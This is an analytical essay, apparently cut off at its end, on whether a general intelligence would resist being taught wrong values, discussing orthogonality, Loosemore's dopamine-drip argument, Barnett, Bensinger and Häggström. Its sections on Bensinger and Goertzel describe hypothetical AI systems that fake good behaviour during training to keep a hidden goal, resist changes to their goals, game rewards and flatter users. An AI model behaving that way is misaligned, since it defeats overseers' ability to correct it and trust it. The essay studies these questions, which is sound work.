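# Would a general intelligence be hard to teach wrong values, and would mistakes in teaching it last?

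## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Much of the field starts from a worry that this is difficult, and that a very capable system with the wrong aims would do great damage. Some writers think this worry is confused, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to recognize that an aim is foolish or cruel. On their view, the problem should shrink as machines improve. Their opponents reply that knowing what people want is different from wanting it, and that a mind can learn bad values as thoroughly as good ones.

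The question involves two claims. The *resistance claim* is that a general learner would be hard to teach false or harmful goals. A general learner is a system that can learn most tasks and subjects a person can, and apply what it learns in new situations. The *short-life claim* is that problems with teaching values fade. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) makes a strong form of the resistance claim, arguing that a system with a harmful fault in its design would detect the contradiction and change itself to be safe. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made the claim more casually in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*. He said an AI with common sense would see no point in turning the world into paperclips, the stock example of a runaway goal.

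Each claim has several readings, and evidence for one reading often gets spent on another. Sorting them out takes a few definitions.

### Belief, goal and value

A *belief* is what a system takes to be true, and observation can count for or against it. A *goal* or *value* is what a system tries to bring about or treats as important. Two doctors can agree on every fact about a painkiller and still disagree about prescribing it, because one cares more about pain and the other more about addiction. Learning more about the drug might not settle their disagreement. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria that lead someone to consistently pick one option over another. This definition also works for machines because it doesn't depend on whether they feel anything.

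The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire as well. Soares (2015) points out in *The Value Learning Problem* that people know natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction, but they feel no pull to adopt that "purpose" and do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. By the same logic, a machine could fully understand its makers' intentions and have no motive to carry them out.

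False beliefs and wrong values are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. Someone who wants to help a patient but believes a medicine is poison will withhold it, which looks just like malice from the outside. Evidence can correct that belief, but someone who wants the patient dead would only use the same evidence to do harm more effectively.

*Value instillation* means getting a system to have the goals and values its makers intend, by training, instruction or design. *Value misspecification* is a gap between the values the makers intend and those their rewards, examples or instructions teach. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* gives an example. A programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper,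 and the Roomba began driving backwards.

Examples can teach the wrong thing, just as rewards can. Soares retells an old parable about a program meant to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the program learned to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on objectives that leave out something people care about. If an objective depends on only *k* of the world's *n* variables, a system that optimises it will often push the other variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result.

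The learning worked in both stories. The Roomba learned exactly what it was rewarded for. If a general intelligence does resist wrong values, it would have to resist them even when the teaching conveys them accurately.

### The orthogonality thesis

The usual reply to the resistance claim is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) introduced in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. For example, a superb planner could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A system with very low intelligence may lack the memory for a complicated motive, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not remain intelligent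 for long.

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it does not follow that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal would be easy in practice. It also does not follow that harmful goals are likely. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that writers shift between three positions: that a superintelligence will not necessarily be benign, that there is a substantial chance it won't be, and that one should expect almost no relation between intelligence and motivation. Bostrom's arguments for the thesis support the first position, which is the weakest.

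Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a deliberately narrow version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not too complex to work with and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. His best argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies this. They have to name a goal that no pattern of reward could train an efficient intelligence to follow, and that a highly motivated society with a million years and huge resources would still fail to build into a machine. It is hard to believe that such a goal exists. But Armstrong declines to argue about how goals and intelligence change over time, and he thinks his thesis mainly warns designers that intelligence won't supply good goals by itself.

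So orthogonality refutes the claim that a general learner *could not* have a bad goal, but it is compatible with the claim that giving it one would be *hard*. Only evidence about actual learners can show how hard it would be.

### What the resistance claim can mean

On the mildest reading, a general learner would not misread its instructions. It would know that "cure cancer" does not permit kidnapping test subjects. This is plausible, and language models already do well at it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a simple game-playing agent that may learn to collect keys for their own sake and neglect the chests they open. It points out that any current language model can explain why that is a mistake, and that many known examples of wrongly learned goals come from very simple systems. The second point is a fair complaint about the older evidence. But a system can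 still make a mistake that it is able to explain, as Soares's example of contraceptives shows.

A stronger reading is that a general intelligence would not adopt a bad goal that someone tried to give it. The Quanta column argues that human intelligence is closely tied to goals, a sense of self and a social setting, and that a general intelligence's goals probably could not be "inserted" but would have to develop through its own upbringing. Even if that is right, it is not obviously good news, because its makers could not insert good goals either, and upbringings can go wrong.

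Another claim is that a general learner might take up a bad goal and *drop it on reflection*. The clearest source is the physicist David Deutsch, who argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that objectives are ideas like any others, which a thinking being creates, criticises and improves. On this view, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through to play for the most interesting position, or refuse to play. Yet Deutsch thinks such minds can still be taught badly. He expects some AGIs to be criminals, and he argues that for hundreds of thousands of years human societies trained their children, all of them creative thinkers, to be psychologically unable to depart from custom. If he is right about prehistory, general learners can absorb crippling values and pass them on for a very long time.

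In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the case for AI as a threat to human survival relies on two different senses of "intelligence". A machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve whatever goal one has. A generally intelligent machine could reason about ethics, and they see no reason it would not also question its own goal.

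Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a general intelligence might well question its goal and then keep it. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it changes its mind, that standard is its present goal. A machine built to make paperclips would decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to. Keeping its present goal would nearly always lead to more. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. He and Häggström both allow exceptions, such as when a stronger agent threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal.

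The argument works for an agent that has a single final goal and knows what that goal is. Häggström grants that people, by contrast, are unsure what they want, try out different life goals, and are fairly easy for others to influence. A learner with many half-formed values could use some of them to criticise the rest, but it would not necessarily keep the kind ones.

### What the short-life claim can mean

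One reading is about *engineering*: the problem goes away because researchers solve it as systems become more general. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) supplies a reason to expect this. Human happiness is a complicated, context-sensitive concept, but so are concepts in general, and getting an AI to understand human values is therefore a special case of getting AI right. General progress should bring it along. (It should bring the understanding along, anyway. The motive is another matter.)

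Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, offered a different reason in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview. He gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people who focus on the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually and researchers would correct safety problems as they appeared. Bergal (2019) reports in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* that Shah also expected more powerful systems to become easier to interpret. But researchers could keep correcting faults indefinitely without running out of them, and avoiding extinction falls well short of solving the problem.

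*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) takes the opposite view because language models are dramatically more capable than those of three years earlier, yet sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the cost of truth, has persisted across generations. This is evidence against sycophancy disappearing quickly, but it could persist and still become rarer.

The other reading is that wrong values *wear off* in a system that has them. A pupil might lose them after leaving the teacher and hearing other opinions. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change these. For a model, the question is therefore whether further training removes wrong values.

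The resistance claim and the wearing-off reading are also in tension. A learner stubborn enough to resist bad lessons would also hold on to any it did learn. Both can be true only if the learner is stubborn about bad values and open to good ones, and that requires an explanation of how it tells them apart.

### How a language model gets its values

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next, and the training program adjusts the weights to make −log *p* smaller on average. Nobody writes down any values at this stage, but Heylighen argues that the model absorbs them anyway, because most authors write what their readers find morally acceptable. After "Killing innocent people is", the continuation "morally wrong" is far more probable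 than "OK". He concludes that the model learns knowledge and values together and that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

This is a persuasive account of the values a model has by default, but a weaker account of why it would resist learning wrong ones. Human text also contains propaganda and the speeches of villains, and a model prompted with the start of such a speech is likely to continue it. Heylighen himself notes that different prompts produce answers that seem to imply inconsistent values. A model that learns decency from text can presumably learn other values from other text. Experiments could test one of his claims, that forcing a single overriding goal on a language model would make it less flexible and so less intelligent.

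The next step is *fine-tuning*, in which developers continue training the pretrained model on a much smaller set of examples, often conversations in which an assistant answers the way they would like. The calculation can be the same as in pretraining, and it works the same way on bad examples as on good ones. A few thousand examples can change a model's manner a good deal.

After that, developers usually train with *rewards*. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Sometimes people provide the scores by comparing two answers and picking the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict those choices, so that it can score far more answers than people could read. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score answers by comparing a result with the known answer or running the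 code against tests. Misspecification can arise here because raters may like an answer that is wrong, and code can pass a test without doing its job, a failure called reward hacking that has a long record.

Last come *written instructions*. A developer places a text ahead of the user's message that tells the model how to behave, and the model continues from there. This changes no weights. An instruction takes effect at once and lapses when someone deletes it, so a model that obeys a bad instruction has not thereby acquired a bad value in the way a badly trained one has. (Some developers also use written principles during training, to grade answers, and what the model learns that way does stay in the weights.)

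### What each reading predicts

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance: no misreading | More capable models make fewer mistakes about what a person wanted | Capable models that still get the intention wrong |
| Resistance: a bad goal does not take | More capable models are harder to train into harmful conduct, or lose general ability as they take it up | Strong models that learn harmful conduct as easily as weak ones and stay as able as before |
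| Resistance: dropped on reflection | A learner with time to reason abandons a bad goal without outside correction | Reasoning that defends the bad goal or serves it |
| Short life: engineering | Each kind of fault becomes rarer from one generation of systems to the next, and stays rare in new settings | Old faults that return in new forms |
| Short life: wearing off | Bad habits fade under further training, or, in people, after the teaching stops | Habits that outlast both |

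Deutsch would not accept today's language models as a test of the rows on resistance. He thinks that training a program to meet a testable objective is the wrong way to build a thinking being, so if a model learned something vile, he would only take it as confirmation that the model wasn't one. In his view, people are the only general learners anyone has observed. We therefore have to rely partly on evidence from people, although no one trains children the way language models are trained, by adjusting billions of numbers to reduce −log *p*.

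## The machine told to make people happy

In a 2012 New Yorker article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure. He thought it might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a variant in which the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Both machines follow their instructions literally, with horrible results.

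Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that no machine clever enough to carry out such a plan would go through with it. His argument has six steps:

1. A machine that nobody can stop must be very intelligent, so it understands its own limits. It knows that its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, that new information can overturn old conclusions, and that it often has to cut its reasoning short, which can change the answer.
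2. Its planner works out that "maximise human happiness" calls for dopamine drips.
3. Almost everything else it knows about people contradicts this. They violently object, and its own programmers tell it that the plan comes from a design error.
4. The machine therefore has overwhelming evidence that its planner has made a mistake of the kind it knows it can make.
5. It goes ahead only if its design makes it treat its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
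6. A machine with that doctrine knows it is fallible and has to act as if it weren't. It would have brushed aside inconvenient evidence throughout its development as well, so it would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

He insists that none of this relies on human morality. The machine would be contradicting itself whatever its values were.

Loosemore blames the story on one style of design. In that design, the machine stores statements about the world, derives new ones by rules, and uses a formula to score every possible state of the world. Its goal is another statement, so a single badly written line can make the whole machine go wrong. His alternative is a mind made of a very large number of small elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. People read a smudged word in roughly this way, by combining weak clues from the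 shapes of the letters, the grammar and the subject of the sentence. In such a mind, "make people happy" would get its meaning from thousands of connections to consent, pain, boredom and what people say they want, and a plan to drug everyone would clash with most of them.

He counts about seven billion working examples of this kind of mind and none of the logical kind. If anyone got a logical machine close to human level, he expects it would recommend being converted to the second design, because it would predict that its internal contradiction would make it unstable.

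The argument looks stronger when we consider how the drip machine passed its early tests. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* describes a programmer who asks a machine to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights, write a sonnet, and defend a line of the sonnet against criticism. The machine has to guess what the programmer means each time. A machine that ignored as much context as the drip plan does would have failed at the start, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move the block.

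Language models support this. They are neural networks, much closer to Loosemore's second design than to his first, and they interpret requests in context. He deserves credit for predicting this, because many people in 2014 still pictured a future AI that would follow rules literally. But he also predicted that such systems would be "inherently stable", and whether he was right about that depends on whether he was right to call the drip a mistake.

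### Whose mistake is it?

In a discussion of the essay, Loosemore gave another example, a gardening machine whose goal is to pick some strawberries. It concludes that it must use a flamethrower, though it knows that only smears of charcoal will reach the kitchen. That is a mistake by the machine's own standards, because the plan destroys the strawberries. The drip might not be a mistake in this sense, because if the happiness machine's code counts units of pleasure, the drip delivers enormous numbers of them. That machine can agree that its programmers meant something else and still have no false conclusion to withdraw.

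One reader of the essay made this point using labels for the rules. Programmers want benevolence but write a rule, B001, that doesn't quite capture it. The reader asked why a machine that maximises B001 would switch to B002 on noticing that its programmers would have preferred it. Loosemore replied that the reader was assuming the very thing in dispute. But Loosemore himself assumes that the machine holds its goal as a kind of conclusion, which evidence about its programmers can undermine. Some machines might work like that, but someone would have to build them that way.

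### The smiling faces

Loosemore also discusses a dispute that began in 2006 between the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky imagined training a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then designing a superintelligence to seek whatever the network classed as smiling. He thought the machine might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. It would appear to work well during development, and would go wrong only when it became cleverer than its programmers and had the technology to make smileys by the trillion.

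Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Loosemore suspects most people would side with Hibbard.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were thinking of different machines. In Yudkowsky's, the network that recognises smiles is a separate part, finished before the rest becomes clever. A million labelled pictures might not include a molecular smiley, so nothing guarantees that the network will class one as "not happiness". The rest of the machine could know exactly what a smiley is and pursue it anyway, because the network supplies the goal. In Hibbard's machine, the same intelligence runs the galaxy and judges the faces. Neither design is inevitable, but developers do build systems somewhat like Yudkowsky's. When they train a language model against a second model that predicts human ratings,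 the second model often stays fixed while the first improves.

Yudkowsky complained in 2011 that critics like Hibbard imagined a ghost in the machine that would read the code and correct the programmers' errors. Loosemore answered that no ghost is necessary, because programmers could add code that stops the machine whenever its plan doesn't match what they now say they intended. Yudkowsky had agreed that this was an extremely good idea, but he worried that a machine designed to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this absurd, because he saw no reason for the machine to rewire them before asking whether they minded. He accused Yudkowsky of quietly putting efficiency above every other priority, when a designer could just as well put it near the bottom.

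Loosemore correctly distinguishes a rule to ask before acting from a goal of getting a yes. The goal would give the machine a reason to perform the brain surgery that the rule forbids. But his claim that the fix is trivial is harder to believe, because the machine would have to decide which of its actions need permission and whether a slanted question counts as asking. Getting it to decide these things honestly would again require instilling values in it.

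### Davis's common sense

Ernest Davis gave AI Impacts a simpler version of the argument in 2019. He said that any intelligence comparable to a person's will need common sense, which its makers will have to build in. Once it has common sense, it will see no point in turning the world into paperclips, or in committing mass murder on the way to fetch the milk. He also expected designers to put in moral rules "when it becomes necessary". He answered the objection that philosophers haven't solved ethics in 2,000 years by saying that a robot only has to understand ethics well enough to avoid doing "spectacularly foolish and evil things".

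So Davis's machine behaves well because engineers made it that way. He attributed to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the hope that a well-designed superintelligence would develop an ethics better than ours. He doubted that anyone could arrange this, and he thought it would be very bad if they did, because such a "super ethics" might decide that the best course was to exterminate humanity. Nobody who trusted intelligence to bring good values with it would worry about that. Davis's argument supports relying on competent engineering, but it gives rather weak support to the claim that a general intelligence would be hard to teach wrong values.

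He gave less than a one in a hundred chance that autonomous AI would be one of our major problems within the next two hundred years. He also said that startling progress on machine understanding would shorten his timeline and make the safety problem harder. Asked what would impress him, he mentioned a program that could read a simple story and answer questions about it, which language models now do routinely.

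### Knowing and caring

The main reply to Loosemore and Davis is that a system may understand an intention perfectly and not share it. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* gives the example of a person very high on the psychopathy spectrum who claimed to feel no emotional empathy. Until a rather late age, this person thought crying was a strategy for winning sympathy, yet was socially successful and even charismatic. They realised the pain was real only when a partner was weeping in their arms. They now claim a sophisticated intellectual understanding of what others feel, which makes up for the emotional response they lack. This is one person's account of themselves, but it shows that someone can behave well socially without understanding other people's pain, and can understand that pain without sharing it.

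The same essay separates two claims that MIRI's earlier writing conflated. The first is that a machine can do great harm merely by being indifferent to something people care about, as builders are to the ants whose nests they pave over. The second is that making a machine care is very difficult, even for people who take every precaution. The dopamine drip illustrates the first claim but doesn't support the second, because the programmers in that story wrote a one-sentence instruction and took no further care.

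Language models reopened the argument. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should now consider alignment easier than they once did, because OpenAI's GPT-4 did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. He distinguished between a system *understanding* human values, its makers being able to *specify* those values, and the system *caring* about them. To specify values is to have a function that the makers can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A system's understanding doesn't guarantee that its makers can do this, since the system might lie about our values or stay silent.

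Barnett disagreed with MIRI about how hard it would be to specify human values to a machine. He accepted that MIRI never expected advanced machines to fail to understand those values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about maximising them. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, as a pretty realistic picture of AI. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, a person wishes for their mother to be away from the centre of a burning building, and a genie might grant the wish by throwing her out of it. Barnett expected that AI systems in the near future would not fail dramatically at tasks like these. People could ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as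 reliable as an ordinary person's.

Barnett summarised MIRI's response as saying that the hard part had always been getting a machine to care, as in the slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care". He went back to the essay behind the slogan, by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, and found a different warning, about a genie that cares intensely about the goal its programmers wrote down but not about what they meant. On that view, wording the goal is a serious problem, and it is the one that language models have made easier. Bensinger has admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not expect machines to handle language this well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky applauded someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

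Barnett seems to be right about the history, but it is less clear that a model's moral judgement would be good enough to build on. A model that judges ordinary outcomes well can still misjudge strange ones, and a powerful system searching for the highest score will find those strange outcomes, as Yudkowsky's machine did with its smileys. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and says that the old essays never demanded it, but human judgement has never been tested against that kind of search either.

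### A coin and a wish for heads

Bensinger argued that caring should be harder to teach than understanding because reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A flaw in reasoning that makes a machine worse at biochemistry will probably make it worse at economics too, so training on almost any hard subject tends to remove the flaw. Indifference to human welfare doesn't make the machine worse at either subject, so the same training doesn't tend to remove it.

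Some numbers make the difference plain. Suppose teachers have convinced a learner that a certain coin lands heads 90% of the time. It holds this at odds of 999 to 1 against the only alternative it considers, that the coin is fair. Then it watches 20 tosses and sees ten heads and ten tails. Each head counts slightly in the teachers' favour, because a head is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely with their coin as with a fair one. Each tail counts heavily against them, because a tail is 0.5/0.1 = 5 times as likely with a fair coin. Taken together, the tosses favour the fair coin by

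5¹⁰ / 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 27,000 to 1.

Under Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its old odds by this ratio. It had been falsely taught that the odds of the coin being fair were 1 to 999, so after twenty tosses its odds are about 27,000 to 999, or 27 to 1 in favour.

Now suppose the teachers made the learner *want* heads. A result of ten heads and ten tails is equally likely whether it wants heads, wants tails or doesn't mind, so the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change what it wants, though the ten tails disappoint it. Better knowledge may even make it try harder to get heads. At the start it expected about 18 heads in any 20 tosses, so it had little reason to tamper with the coin. It now expects about ten, so swapping in a coin that does land heads 90% of the time would gain it nearly eight more.

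The example makes false beliefs look a little easier to correct than they are. The learner will change its belief only if it sees the tosses, treats them as evidence and starts with some doubt. Experiments that implant false beliefs in language models test how well real systems meet those conditions.

The example also leaves out the trainer. Critics of Bensinger pointed out that a training program adjusts a model after whatever its makers count as an error, which can include bad conduct. If half the training examples test whether a model does the right thing, wrong values will be penalized as much as false facts. Bensinger replied with the example of trainers who want a machine to fill the universe with diamonds. Suppose its goal becomes digits of pi instead, but it believes that it will get more of them by acting as if its goal were diamonds. It will behave perfectly in training, so training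 won't change its goal. He added that values, unlike skills, don't tend to arrive together. Getting better at one video game helps with others, but nothing pushes a machine that has picked up half of human values to acquire the rest. The critics replied that a model that had learned never to lie would be penalized for refusing to lie to Nazis, so training would push it towards a more refined rule.

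The critics are right that training can correct a want. But somebody has to recognise the bad conduct and decide to penalise it, whereas the coin case needs no supervisor. A malicious trainer or a careless scoring rule would train good values out of a model just as efficiently. This matters for the resistance claim because that claim is about a learner whose teachers are wrong.

### Would it question its goal?

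Müller and Cannon would object that the learner with the coin is too simple. A general intelligence, in their account, can widen the frame of a problem. An adult playing chess with a small child may see that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. The usual disaster stories depend on the same ability, since a chess program becomes a threat to humanity only if it can look beyond the board and notice that it needs electricity and computing power. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a vastly improved Go-playing machine could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but couldn't think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

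Häggström answers that a superintelligent machine can *consider* any thought that a person can, but won't necessarily *accept* it. More intelligence can make acceptance less likely, as it does with the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to this machine, it can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, and correctly conclude that it isn't. The line is not arbitrary, because bribery and electricity help the machine to win and a new goal wouldn't.

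This works if a machine can have one fixed final goal, which Häggström assumes. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise some worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine which did so had never been a paperclip maximiser, and that its goal must have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. He concedes that this is a bit circular. It also doesn't help anyone predict what a real machine will do, because after any apparent change of goal one can say that the machine had a more complicated goal all along.

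For Müller and Cannon's argument to work, though, the machine must do much more than think about its goal. It must have some other standard to judge the goal by, it must let that standard override the goal, and the standard must be a decent one. They point out, correctly, that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. This shows that such minds are possible, but not that the revisions are improvements. They even remark that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction the best outcome ethically, and that a superintelligent being might come to agree, which is exactly Davis's fear about super ethics.

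### Would knowing right from wrong move it?

Perhaps moral truth could supply the standard. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines two arguments to that effect and rejects both.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, it would be hard to remove moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent system without damaging its intelligence. Dung replies that this would at most make the machine an excellent moral reasoner, whose only goal could still be to make paperclips.

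That is too quick, because Railton is making a suggestion about how minds learn. If caring about people is part of how a mind comes to understand them, caring and understanding could be very hard to separate in practice, even if separating them is possible in principle. Dung comes close to allowing this. He says that undermining the orthogonality thesis would require showing that a system needs particular goals to learn particular abilities, and he leaves open whether a system could master a wide range of real-world tasks whatever its reward. His evidence that goals and abilities are independent comes from programs that become superb at maximising almost any score their trainers choose, even when the way to a high score is to move in circles forever. But those programs play video games, and learning to live among people might be different.

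Dung also has to explain why people revise their deepest goals if a superintelligence wouldn't. He suggests that our truly final goals may be drives like breathing and eating, which we don't revise either. Or people and machines may differ because a process outside the machine's own reasoning sets its goals. The first explanation fits badly with the fact that some people fast to death for a cause. The second is more plausible, at least for machines trained with external rewards.

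The other argument draws on the philosophy of ethics and requires three assumptions, which Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. They are that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels it to act accordingly (moral internalism). Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the field accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The true share is probably smaller, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

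Even people who hold both views get less reassurance from them than they might hope. Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Consider an ethics professor who reasons impeccably about duty but feels no inclination to do hers. Internalists usually accept that such amoralists exist, but deny that she is making a moral judgement when she says "I ought to". In the same way, if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't meant what it said, which Dung notes is not comforting.

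The argument also works only if the moral truth is good for humanity. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom considers what would follow if pleasure were the only good. A machine that acted on this would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are nowhere near the best arrangement. So a machine that knew the moral truth and acted on it faithfully might do something much like the dopamine drip. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine gets almost the entire accessible universe and people keep the Milky Way.

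### Starting close enough

A more modest hope is that a machine with nearly good values would want help getting the rest right. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* develops this idea using a concept from mathematics. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and the bowl is the "basin of attraction" of its lowest point. If good values are like that point, the makers of an AI can get some things wrong at first, as long as they start it somewhere inside the bowl.

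The mechanism is *value learning*, in which a machine treats its goal as its current best estimate of what people want. This makes the goal something like a belief again. Suppose the learner with the coin pursues heads only because it estimates that its owner prefers them. It starts with odds of 999 to 1 that its owner will cheer for heads nine times out of ten, rather than having no preference and cheering for either side equally often. After ten cheers for heads and ten for tails, the same arithmetic as before gives odds of 27 to 1 that the owner has no preference, and the learner stops pursuing heads.

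For this to work in a real machine, three conditions have to hold. First, the machine must be willing to change its goal, and it can't use that goal to decide whether to do so, because by that standard the answer would always be no. Second, it must understand that people want it to be aligned with them, and care that they do. Third, its changes have to add up to progress without ever taking it out of the basin, and *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* treats this as a large scientific research project for people and capable machines together. Because of the condition about caring, the argument doesn't rule out bad goals that last. The essay acknowledges that a machine with no interest in what people want is outside the basin, and nothing in the argument would bring it in.

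The essay offers reasoning that a machine might use to strengthen its own commitment to the goal it was given. Living things get their purposes from evolution, and manufactured things get theirs from their makers. An AI's purpose is therefore whatever its designers intended, or should have intended if they made a mistake, and selfishness has no place in it. A machine that already wanted to fulfil its purpose could learn a lot from this, but any other machine could accept it all as a definition and behave as before. The essay also warns that language models may find the reasoning unnatural, because they learn from text written by people and will tend to think as if they were people.

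Nobody knows how wide the basin is, or how many others there are. Häggström, crediting Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal as a point that moves over time and asks where it can come to rest. It can rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place on the Moral Realism Tall Order. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, in which case the machine's makers would need to start it near a good one. A bad resting place could have a basin too, and a learner that started inside it would make itself steadily worse by reflecting.

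The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is more hopeful about teaching. He conjectures that if people teach a system human values consistently and thoroughly as it grows to human-level intelligence, and it has little computing power to spare, it will very probably hold those values when it reaches that level. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* replies that many people may not hold humane values very deeply, and may behave decently because others reward and punish them. A machine that behaved well for the same reason would pass every test until it became too powerful to punish. A machine might also learn our values sincerely and then follow them to conclusions we would reject. One of Goertzel's readers gave the example of animals. People's concern for cows competes with their liking for beef, but a machine doesn't eat, so it could start with roughly human views about animals and soon value a cow's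 life as much as a person's.

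## People who act better than their beliefs

If people are the only general learners anyone has observed, as Deutsch thinks, it makes sense to ask how they cope with bad teaching. The answer looks encouraging at first, because people believe false, cruel and contradictory things and most of them are kind to their neighbours anyway. A general intelligence might likewise sincerely accept something vile its makers taught it and still do very little harm. This hope is more modest than the resistance claim, because it assumes that the learner accepts the bad lesson but doesn't act on it.

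### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is a Missouri boy who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a slave running away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck begins to feel guilty. Everyone he knows treats slaves as property, so he believes he is helping to rob Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. When Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified. He decides to turn Jim in, feels better at once and sets off in the canoe to do it. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. Then two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, so he says the man is white, and he believes he did so out of cowardice.

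In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) uses the episode to study what happens when sympathy conflicts with a "bad morality", meaning principles that he and his readers deeply disapprove of. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to bring someone misfortune, as distinct from a judgement about what one ought to do. Bennett notices that all the reasons Huck considers favour turning Jim in: Miss Watson did nothing to him, he could have paddled ashore and told somebody, and Jim's children belong to a man he doesn't even know. Huck has no argument against these reasons, but Jim's words make him feel sick. It never occurs to him that slavery might be wrong, or that he can't be stealing Jim because nobody can own a person.

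Huck's case is a problem for the idea that a general learner would drop a bad goal on reflection. Huck reflects as hard as he can, which brings him closer to handing Jim over, and Jim escapes because Huck fails to act on his beliefs. A much better thinker might have questioned the premise. But a boy who reasoned only slightly better from the same premises, and had more self-control, would have sent Jim back to slavery.

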